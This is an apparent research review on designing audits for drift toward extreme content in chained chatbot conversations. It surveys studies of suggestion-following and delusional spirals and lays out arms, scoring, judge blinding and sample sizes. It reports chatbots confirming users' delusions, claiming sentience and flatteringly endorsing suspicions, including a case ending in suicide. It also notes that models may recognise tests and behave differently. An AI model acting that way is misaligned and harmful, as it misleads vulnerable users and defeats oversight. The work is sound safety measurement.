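Researchers who script a simulated user have to decide how often that user follows a chatbot's suggestions. They can use logs of real conversations to see how often people follow them, much as researchers used viewing panels to see what people watched on YouTube.

### Three hundred ChatGPT histories

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. The analysis used the 756,000 turns from January 2023 to October 2025, because too few participants were active outside those months.

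The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. About half of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in four European countries, and 63% were under 35. All were committed users willing to share their chats, and occasional users may behave differently. Most of the conversations happened before anyone asked for them, whereas users in WildChat, a large public collection of chats, knew from the start that others would see what they typed.

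GPT-4o labelled the turns. It received each ChatGPT message together with the user's next message, and judged whether the user had accepted a proposed follow-up or supplied information that ChatGPT had asked for. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and passed over one in 24.6%. The other 57.1% contained no suggestion. When there was one, users therefore followed it about 43% of the time:

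18.3 ÷ (18.3 + 24.6) = 0.43

This is probably an overestimate of how often people accept a new direction. Someone who answers "How old are you?" counts as following, although ChatGPT may only be asking so it can finish what the user requested. The figures also leave out users who refuse a suggestion by closing the window, because there is no next message to label. The labels contain errors too, since GPT-4o matched human judgements on only 75% of the turns in a test sample of 262.

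Recording whether a user followed a suggestion also doesn't measure how extreme the suggestion was. An offer to write a meal plan and an offer to investigate a cover-up get the same label if the user says yes. The most common topics in the histories were health and finance. If people mostly accepted milder suggestions and declined more extreme ones, their choices would make chains less extreme, however often they said yes.

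### More suggestions or more agreement?

Karnam and colleagues report that the share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because the exact figures are hard to interpret. In the paper's summary of its findings, they are percentages of conversations, but in the later discussion they are a change in the average percentage of turns. According to the same discussion, conversations without any suggestion remained the majority throughout. That can't be right if users followed a suggestion in almost half of conversations and declined every suggestion in many others.

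The rise also doesn't show that people became more compliant. If each suggestion always has a 43% chance of being accepted, regardless of the others, then 43% of conversations with one suggestion will contain an accepted one, as will 81% (1 − 0.57³) of conversations with three. ChatGPT made suggestions more often after the release, which could explain much of the increase. Participants also used it more for role-play and less for programming.

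A similar problem affects the finding that conversations were longer when users followed suggestions. Karnam and colleagues take this as a sign that suggestions deepen conversations, which may be true, but a longer conversation also gives the user more chances to follow at least one suggestion.

Follow rates depend heavily on the interface. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp question-answering service with 96 users, who had to request follow-up suggestions before seeing any. When they had the option to request suggestions, users chose a suggestion as their next action 4.3% of the time, but 64% of requests for suggestions led the user to select at least one. Both figures describe the same users and feature, so an auditor who borrows a follow rate needs to check what it is a percentage of.

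### Ten suggestions in a row

Many simple audits use a simulated user who always accepts. Suppose that real users accept each suggestion with probability 0.43, independently of what came before. The chance that one accepts ten in a row is:

0.43¹⁰ ≈ 0.00022, or about 1 in 4,600

An audit that accepts every suggestion for ten steps therefore follows a path that real users rarely take. Even this assumes that every reply contains a suggestion and that the conversation lasts long enough, but the donated conversations averaged six turns.

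Whether a user accepts a suggestion probably depends on whether they accepted earlier ones, though. A user who has just accepted two suggestions about supermarket profits may be absorbed in the subject and likely to accept a third. Acceptance also varies between people and with how they use a chatbot. When participants treated ChatGPT as a companion, 42.3% of conversations contained a followed suggestion, compared with 25.3% when they treated it as an adviser.

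These differences can matter a lot. In the right-hand column below, half of users accept 70% of suggestions and the other half accept 16%, so the average is still 43%.

| Accepted in a row | Everyone accepts 43% | Half accept 70%, half accept 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 1 in 68 | 1 in 12 |
| 10 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 71 |

The 70% and 16% are invented, but they show why an average follow rate is not enough. If willing users exist, they will make up nearly everyone who reaches the tenth step, and they may be unusual in other ways. Karnam and colleagues have the data to count consecutive acceptances directly, and those counts would be more useful to an auditor than either column.

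### Nineteen people who reported harm

The most detailed logs of conversations that went badly wrong come from people who sought help afterwards. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. The users came through a survey, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. In one case, a user who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

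The researchers used a Gemini model to check every message for 28 features. About 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. These rates apply only to the 19 logs, not to chatbot users in general. All 19 logs contained some evidence of delusions, as expected, since the researchers had excluded logs without any.

Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Such messages may keep people talking, but people already deeply attached to a chatbot would both declare their love and stay longer. The researchers acknowledge that the cause could run either way. The difference in length is their closest result on drift, because they did not measure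 whether messages became more delusional turn by turn.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. They appear to have used nearly the same logs, so the two studies are not independent evidence. A model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, as 15.3% of user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages did. The researchers then predicted each label from the earlier ones:

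log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + sum of β × z over the pathways to that speaker

Here z is the accumulated effect of earlier delusional messages along one pathway, such as from the user to the chatbot. z rises with each such message and then fades. β is the strength of the effect, and the half-life is the number of turns z takes to fade by half.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
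|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence overall. Their average effect was 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that the chatbot's next message will endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

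This is the closest that real logs come to showing a chain, since it concerns how a chatbot's outputs affect its later outputs. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between one person's conversations. If someone has one chat about recipes and another about awakening a sentient AI, the chatbot's messages within each chat will resemble one another because the subject stays the same, and the estimate of influence will include some of that resemblance.

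Much of the gap between 1.09 and 0.39 arises because the chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, so their self-influence accumulated from more endorsements. The strength and half-life of self-influence are similar for chatbots and users.

The results describe persistence more than escalation, since a chatbot that calls a user's theory promising and later calls the user a prophet might get the same yes-or-no label both times. Mehta and colleagues say that establishing cause would require an experiment, but that deliberately prolonging someone's delusions would be unethical.

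*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would reply to 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of the original spirals. The test measures whether a chatbot can recover once a conversation has gone wrong, but it can't show whether it would have let the conversation go wrong in the first place.

### A week of Claude conversations

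Estimating a rate of harm requires a sample that includes people who were not harmed. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one to rate the rest.

The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because people may act on a false belief without mentioning it in the chat.

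The rate varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. A chatbot used mainly for coding could therefore have a low overall rate even if the rate in its personal conversations were much higher.

Sharma and colleagues examined how conversations they had already rated moderate or severe changed over the turns. Most of those that risked distorting beliefs escalated. Typically, users asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and they built a more elaborate theory on the answer. Most conversations that risked distorting value judgements or actions stayed at a similar level. For example, someone might ask Claude to write one text message after another to a partner without the requests becoming more serious.

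This is better evidence of escalation than the donated logs, but the method is coarse. The researchers sorted 7,200 conversations into 132 clusters and had a model judge the trajectory from a summary of each cluster, rather than scoring each turn. Each judgement covered about 55 conversations on average.

Choosing conversations because they reached a high level also favours those that rose. If scores merely fluctuated, the sample would include conversations that started mild and happened to become severe, but leave out those that stayed mild. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers chose the value and action cases the same way and most of those stayed stable. They would need to score the unflagged conversations too to find out how often an ordinary conversation escalates.

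Anthropic's earlier research seemed to point the other way. In a 2025 study of supportive conversations, it found that users' language typically became more positive as they talked. Miles McCain, who worked on both studies, told Axios that "the absence of clear negative spirals is reassuring" (*How Claude became an emotional support bot*, 2025).

The two findings are compatible. People who are told they have made a historic discovery may sound happier with every turn, so a measure of mood could miss the problem or even count it as an improvement. User ratings have the same weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

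Such interactions also became more common in that sample between late 2024 and late 2025. This increase happened over months rather than over turns, and the people who left ratings may also have changed. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any particular model.

### Who is missing from the logs

Logs from people who were harmed can't show how common harm is, because they leave out everyone else. Even if all 19 users in the delusion studies had flattering chatbots, millions of unharmed people might have had equally flattering ones. Finding out what distinguishes a dangerous conversation would require logs from similar users who talked just as much and weren't harmed.

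Ordinary donations also have gaps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed conversations with the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI that users had chosen to share. It excluded short conversations and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 145 of the 553 donated. Some spirals may begin as role-play, so this filter could remove their early stages. A few very long conversations also dominated the Replika data, where the mean length was 564 turns and the median was 30, so an average over turns would mostly describe those few.

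Random sampling avoids these problems but finds very few cases. At the rate of 0.076% found for Claude, a sample of 1,000 conversations has a 47% chance of containing no severe cases.

Searching a large collection for bad cases finds more of them, but the search criteria determine what those cases look like. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat for replies that encouraged unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, among other problems. They kept 322 real opening messages from 3.2 million prompts. They also selected 229 conversations because the first reply was acceptable and a later one was not, so every conversation in that set got worse.

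Rare cases are also difficult to label. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in measurement could change such figures considerably. In a million messages, a classifier that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other messages would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If the false alarms are spread evenly over the turns, they will hide much of any real increase.

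The 300 ChatGPT histories may offer the best compromise, since Karnam and colleagues did not select people for having been harmed. If ChatGPT had the same rate of severe cases as Claude, the 138,000 conversations would include about 105, although a few people might account for most of them. Only Karnam and colleagues could score the severe conversations turn by turn and compare them with the rest, because they promised not to share the histories and plan to delete them within three years of finishing the project.

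## Designing a drift audit for chained outputs

An auditor without access to real chat histories has to generate chains. The auditor can take much of the design from the YouTube studies, especially the comparison arms. Some of those studies' methods fail on a system that writes its own material, but others become much easier.

### Where the analogy fails

YouTube picks from a catalogue of existing videos, so an auditor can in principle estimate what share of the catalogue is extreme and check whether the recommender shows a larger share. Because a chatbot has no catalogue, the only baseline for its replies is what the same model writes under other conditions, and the auditor has to generate that text too. Scoring also takes more work. A YouTube video needs only one score, however many sock puppet accounts reach it, but two chains rarely contain the same reply, so the auditor has to score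 every reply.

Replaying a real person's history also stops working with chat. The control bots on YouTube could replay someone's viewing because a video stays the same whatever the sidebar showed beforehand, but a chat message usually responds to the previous reply. If a log contains "Yes, and which of those companies was worst?" and the model names no companies this time, the message makes no sense. The auditor could paste in the recorded replies as well, but then only the final reply would come from the model under test, so there would be no chain to audit. A fixed list of prompts works only if each one makes sense by itself, such as "How much of the price of bread is wheat?"

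An auditor can copy a conversation partway through because a model's context is text. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could clear an account's watch history, but they couldn't duplicate an account halfway through an experiment, so four bots had to watch the same 60 videos. With a language model, an auditor can save the context at step 12, run it forward fifty times, then delete one sentence from the saved copy and run it fifty more times. The two sets of runs start from contexts that are identical except for that sentence, so any systematic difference between them comes from the deletion.

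Exact copying requires the API, the programming interface through which the auditor supplies the whole context, but the API may not behave like the product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, with more harmful behaviour on the website. Each opening message got only one conversation per set-up, so some of these differences could be chance, but ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. A reasonable compromise is to run the full design through the API and repeat the most important arms in the product with fewer chains.

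### Choosing an extremity score

No single score is good enough by itself.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Rude or hateful wording | A courteous claim that supermarkets control the government |
| Political slant | Lean to the left or right | A conspiracy theory with fans on both sides |
| Human risk scale | Harm, as trained readers see it | Small changes, because readers disagree |
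| Stance questions | The position a model reports | Wilder arguments for the same position |
| Embedding distance | Change in meaning | Whether the change is toward an extreme |

Toxicity classifiers are cheap, but the most widely used one, Perspective API, is about to close. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will run until 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service, and several of the faults it describes would make a drift audit unreliable. The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would ignore most of a long chatbot reply. It also missed hatred that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise.

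Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving users version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, cutting the number labelled toxic by 49%. An auditor who scored the early steps before that update and the late steps after it would have found a large drop in toxicity that never happened. The safest course is to store every reply and score them all at the end with the same version of the same scorer.

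Classifiers can also fail to distinguish quoting a claim from making it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites evidence that Perspective flags too much counter-speech, meaning text that opposes hatred. A chatbot that repeats a hateful theory to rebut it could therefore score higher than one that politely agrees with it.

Tone can even move in the opposite direction from content. In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, and negativity fell from 0.31 to 0.13. A toxicity classifier might well register an improvement. But hedging also fell, from 0.39 to 0.10. Two models that agree warmly and hedge less may have become more extreme, and the auditor would have to score their claims to find out.

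The auditor should ask stance questions in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, because questions left in the context become part of the chain.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also measure drift there. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far a model's internal activity moves from its usual assistant character, and reports consistent drift in conversations about therapy and the philosophy of AI. This measure could be a useful early warning, but it can also pick up harmless departures from that character, such as writing a pirate story.

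For the question about food prices, the best choice is probably a written scale for the claims themselves, with sample replies at several points along it. A language model can apply the scale to every reply while people score a random sample. The people will need training, because the two human graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correlated at only 0.41 on individual behaviours and 0.52 on the overall balance of good and bad ones. Each grader agreed more closely with the AI judge than with the other grader.

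### Keeping the judge blind

A model used as a judge should score each step without seeing the earlier ones, because information about earlier steps can change the later scores. This takes more work than pasting in a whole chain and asking for a score at every step.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added a note giving an attempt number and a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation, but in fact drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower with the note, by 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4 for GPT-4.1. Telling models to disregard the note did not reduce the drop in the cases where the researchers tested this.

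The experiment always presented the attempt number with the old score, so it can't show the effect of a step number alone. But withholding the step number has no downside, and telling a judge that a reply comes from step 18 of a drift study gives it an obvious cue to find the reply extreme.

A judge's earlier verdicts can also shift its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after a run of verdicts that mostly went one way. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average. Temkit describes this as a pull toward the earlier verdicts, but the reported average is negative, which under the paper's own formula means a shift away from them. Either effect would distort a drift audit, because a pull toward mild early verdicts would hide a later rise in severity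 and a push away from them would exaggerate it.

Judges should not repair what they score, either. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) found that after models had checked and repaired one piece of mathematics, their false-alarm rate on the next was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after filler of the same length. The models were less likely to flag anything, with no detectable gain in distinguishing correct mathematics from incorrect.

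The judge should therefore see each reply in a fresh context, with replies from all arms and steps shuffled together. A reply such as "Yes, exactly" means nothing alone, so the judge also needs the message it answers, which may reveal roughly where the reply came in the chain. Another model could first restate each reply as a self-contained list of claims, though this might lose some of the reply's force.

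An auditor could avoid numerical scores by asking a language model judge which of two replies, one early and one late, is more extreme. The order of the replies can strongly affect the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. The auditor would therefore have to run each pair in both orders.

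AI judges tend to avoid the ends of a numerical scale, according to research reviewed in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). This can hide drift, since a chain whose true score rises from 85 to 95 might get 80 both times.

A constant bias in the judge does less damage than a changing one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that if a judge makes the same errors before and after a change, they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The exception is a change the judge can't detect at all. For example, if a judge can't recognise coded antisemitism, its scores will stay flat as a chain drifts into it.

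### How far does an unchanged chain move?

Model outputs can vary between identical runs even when temperature, the randomness setting, is zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, nearly every answer was different. Nicholson also fed each answer back in as the next input, and at temperature 0 this produced about as much variety as repeating the same prompt.

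These figures count any change of wording. A harmless paraphrase counts as a new answer, while adding "not" can reverse the meaning but barely changes the overlap between two texts. A drift audit therefore needs to measure its noise floor in the same units as its extremity score.

Kaplan shows how to measure the differences that arise by chance. The study concerns a different kind of drift, the change in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), but the measurement problem is much the same. Each version of a model answered every question twice with nothing changed, so the true difference between the two samples was zero. In a set of 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, the samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

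Only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons came from the AI scorer. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better scorer would.

For chains, the equivalent is an exact duplicate of another arm. The auditor should compare the two at every step, because the noise floor may be much higher at step 20 than at step 2.

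The number of repeats depends on the questions. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives a rule based on how much of the observed difference between questions is real:

G = V_q ÷ (V_q + V_r ÷ n)

Setting the reliability coefficient G to 0.8, a common standard, gives n = 4 × V_r ÷ V_q, where n is the number of runs, V_r is the variance between runs of one question, and V_q is the true variance between questions. For 250 different questions about commercial brands, one or two runs were enough. For five wordings of a single question, the same rule gives about 54 runs, but the data are so uncertain that the answer could be 19, or no finite number could be enough.

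Żatuchin's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the corrected version withdraws them because the figures behind them came from synthetic data. An auditor should run a pilot to choose the number of runs rather than borrow one from another study.

### Four arms and a worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot's suggested questions about food prices lead users toward conspiracy theories. The auditor scores each reply for conspiracy content on a scale from 0 to 100, and all the numbers here are invented. Each starting question gets one first reply, which the auditor copies into every arm, so all the arms start at the same average of 20. Each arm then runs for 20 steps.

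| Arm | Where the next prompt comes from | Context | Score after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | A list of neutral questions | Cleared at each step | 21 |
| Growing | The same list | Kept | 28 |
| Suggestions | The model's first suggestion | Kept | 32 |
| Simulated user | A behaviour policy fitted to logs | Kept | 41 |

An auditor who ran only the suggestions arm would report a drift of 12 points and probably blame the suggestions for all of it. The other arms split the 12 into parts:

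32 − 20 = (21 − 20) + (28 − 21) + (32 − 28) = 1 + 7 + 4

The fresh arm carries nothing from one step to the next, so its 1-point change can only come from noise or from a final question slightly more loaded than the opening one.

The growing arm ends on the same question, word for word, so its extra 7 points come from the accumulated context. These points are the largest part of the drift, even though the questions are neutral. The cause could be the content of the earlier text or its length. To separate the two, the auditor can use the filler control from Mazaheri and Mazaheri and ask the final question after an equally long conversation about gardening. If the answer still scores 28, length is enough to explain the rise.

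The remaining 4 points are due to the suggestions and could arise in two ways. The last suggestion may be a request for something dramatic, or the earlier ones may have changed how the model answers everything. To check, the auditor copies each conversation at step 20 and asks every copy the same question. If the growing and suggestions arms score the same on it, the suggestions have changed what the user asks for but not how the model answers an ordinary question.

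The 4-point difference measures the effect of suggestions within a long conversation. The auditor could also send each suggested question in a fresh context. If the questions score 21, as the neutral ones do, the suggestions affect the score only when combined with the accumulated context.

The simulated user reaches 41, so following the model's suggestions is 9 points milder than that user's own path. Counterfactual bots were used to measure this kind of difference on YouTube. The suggestions still add 4 points to what neutral questions would produce, so whether they raise or lower the score depends on what the person would have typed instead.

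The 41 is also the least reliable number in the table. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the simulated users in a standard test of AI agents with 451 people. On a 100-point scale of realism, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Changing the model's weights closed the gap, but better prompts did not.

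*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that simulated users can make chatbots look more capable than they are, but nobody has shown which way they would bias a measurement of extremity. A simulated user fitted to logs should therefore match real users in how long their messages are, how they differ from one another and when they give up, as well as how often they accept a suggestion. Having two different models play the user would also help, by showing whether both end near 41.

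### How many chains?

Suppose that scores within an arm have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs:

chains per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 4² ≈ 221

The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

| Difference to detect | Chains per arm |
|---|---|
| 9 points | 44 |
| 7 points | 73 |
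| 4 points | 221 |
| 1 point | 3,532 |

Two identical arms of 221 chains each would still differ by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty, so the 1 point in the fresh arm is not worth explaining. The standard deviation has to come from the pilot. If it is 20 instead of 15, detecting the 4-point difference takes 393 chains per arm rather than 221.

Scoring all 20 replies in 221 chains produces 4,420 scores, but these are not independent, because a chain that is extreme at step 12 will probably be extreme at step 13. A standard correction divides the number of scores by:

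1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of scores per chain and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same chain. If ρ is 0.5, the 4,420 scores carry about as much information as 421 independent ones. Temkit's study had 8,387 measurements from only 63 test items, and the same correction reduced them to the equivalent of about 870 independent measurements.

Starting questions cause the same problem. If all 221 chains start from the same ten questions, the results mostly describe those ten. It's better to use 221 different questions and send each one through every arm. This also saves money because the auditor can compare arms within each question. If scores in two arms correlate at 0.5 across questions, detecting the 4-point difference takes 111 questions instead of 221.

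Average scores at step 20 don't show whether the drift was sudden or gradual, which users would care about. A jump at step 2 and a slow climb can end at the same score. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran on the ChatGPT website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start and ChatGPT-5 mostly near the end.

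The auditor should also examine the tail, since a few chains could account for the whole average rise, as with YouTube's rabbit holes. The audit should report the share of chains that pass a high threshold, such as 70, chosen before looking at the results.

### Can a conversation recover?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran a forgetting test on YouTube that auditors can adapt to chatbots. The auditor runs the suggestions arm for 5 or 20 steps, then switches to the neutral list. The forgetting time is the number of steps after the switch until the scores match those of chains that had neutral questions throughout.

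Copying allows a sharper test than YouTube did. From one conversation saved at step 20, the auditor can start several branches:

- One keeps following suggestions.
- One switches to neutral questions and keeps the old text.
- One switches to neutral questions and deletes the old text.
- One opens a new chat in the real product, with its memory feature on.

If scores stay high with the old text and drop immediately without it, the text is causing the drift, and a user can end it by starting a new chat. If scores also start high in the new chat, the product's memory has carried something over. The new-chat test has to run in the product from the first conversation onward, because an API conversation leaves nothing in a consumer account's memory.

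The auditor needs to define "match", and could decide in advance that a conversation has recovered once the equivalence bound is within 3 points and stays there. Kaplan reports this bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Waiting until the difference is no longer statistically significant would be a bad rule, because a small audit would reach that point almost immediately. With 221 chains per arm, the interval extends about 2.3 points on each side, so a limit much stricter than 3 points would need a larger audit.

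The result is hard to predict. Temkit's judges were affected as much by 5 earlier verdicts as by 50, wherever the biased verdicts appeared in the conversation. This suggests that a few extreme steps might matter for as long as they stay in the context. But Kaplan filled the context of a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, with 100 exchanges of subtly harmful medical advice, written as if the model had given it, and the model's answers about self-interest stayed within 2.5 points of its answers after correct advice. Neither study measured political extremity.

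### Arms for search and browsing agents

For agents, the arms have to replace the model's choices instead of a user's.

| Arm | Retrieval chaining | Agentic browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fixed queries, earlier results deleted | Fixed list of pages, notes deleted |
| Growing | The same queries, earlier results kept | The same pages, notes kept |
| Model's choice | Queries the model writes | Links the model opens |
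| Another chooser | Queries from people researching the same question | Links picked at random |

When a model browses the web, it chooses from a limited set of existing links on each page, much like choosing from YouTube's catalogue. The random arm measures where those links lead without the model's choices. Suppose that after 20 pages the model is reading material that scores 45, and the random clicker's material scores 44. In that case, the links around that topic lead toward extremes, and the model's choices have added almost nothing. Without the random arm, an auditor would attribute all of the drift to the model.

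The pages an agent reads and the text it writes need separate scores. An agent could read increasingly wild forums and still write a sober summary, or it could repeat a careful article's claims without the caveats.

Live pages are a problem because they change between runs. Fixed search results, like those Hagar used with TRACE, solve this but remove the feedback that produces a chain. As a compromise, the auditor can save each page the first time any run opens it and give that copy to every later run. Agents will still write queries that no earlier run has tried, so the auditor should also run the arms at the same time, as Chandio and colleagues did with their YouTube puppets.

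### Ceilings, refusals and silent updates

In Kaplan's study, a graded judge gave the best possible mark to 97% of one reference model's answers about self-interest, which left almost no room to detect an improvement. The invented audit has the same problem at the lower end of the scale, because a chain that starts at 20 can fall by at most 20 points but rise by 80. Including some starting questions whose first replies score 40 or 50 would show whether the drift depends on where a chain begins.

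Refusals are a bigger problem if they end chains early, because the missing chains may be the most extreme ones. Suppose that 10% of the chains in the suggestions arm stop early and the rest average 32. The true average could be from 28.8 to 38.8, depending on what the stopped chains would have scored, and that 10-point range is wider than the 4-point effect.

Unreadable answers can leave the size of an effect uncertain. About 7% of the answers in Temkit's study were unreadable. Under the most extreme assumptions about what they would have been, the main effect either nearly disappears or almost doubles.

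The auditor should therefore continue with the next prompt after a refusal and count refusals as a separate result. In the suggestions arm, a refusal may come without a suggestion, so the script needs a fallback, such as the next neutral question. Keeping every chain the same length also avoids a problem that Moore and colleagues had, which was telling whether certain messages prolonged a conversation or appeared because it was already long.

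Updates can change a model in the middle of an audit. In mid-August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API in one set of tests. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tests under the same model name in early October, the ratio had reversed. A different team had run the August tests, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

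If an auditor had run the growing arm in August and the suggestions arm in October, the difference between their results would have reflected the update. The auditor should alternate between the arms throughout the audit and repeat a few fixed questions every day as a check. Żatuchin recommends comparing scores from different periods even when the version name hasn't changed, because providers can alter the software around a model without renaming it. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points between servers running the same model.

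An audit should test a model with step-by-step reasoning both on and off if both settings are available to users. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave the desired answer about self-interest only 1 point less often than a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. That drift came from training, so the results may differ in a long conversation.

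The hardest problem is that the model may recognise the test. AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the most test-like questions about self-interest drifted about as much as answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring. The unmodified model and its medically trained versions mentioned being tested in only 11% to 15% of their reasoning, but for the unmodified model this rose to 39% with 100 correct exchanges in its context and 75% with 100 harmful ones.

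If a model is more likely to detect a test when a chain is longer and more extreme, its outputs may drift less at the steps where drift would otherwise be largest. Auditors can count how often the model mentions being tested at each step. They can also begin with opening messages from real users and make the simulated user type more like a person. These measures won't catch a model that detects the test without mentioning it.
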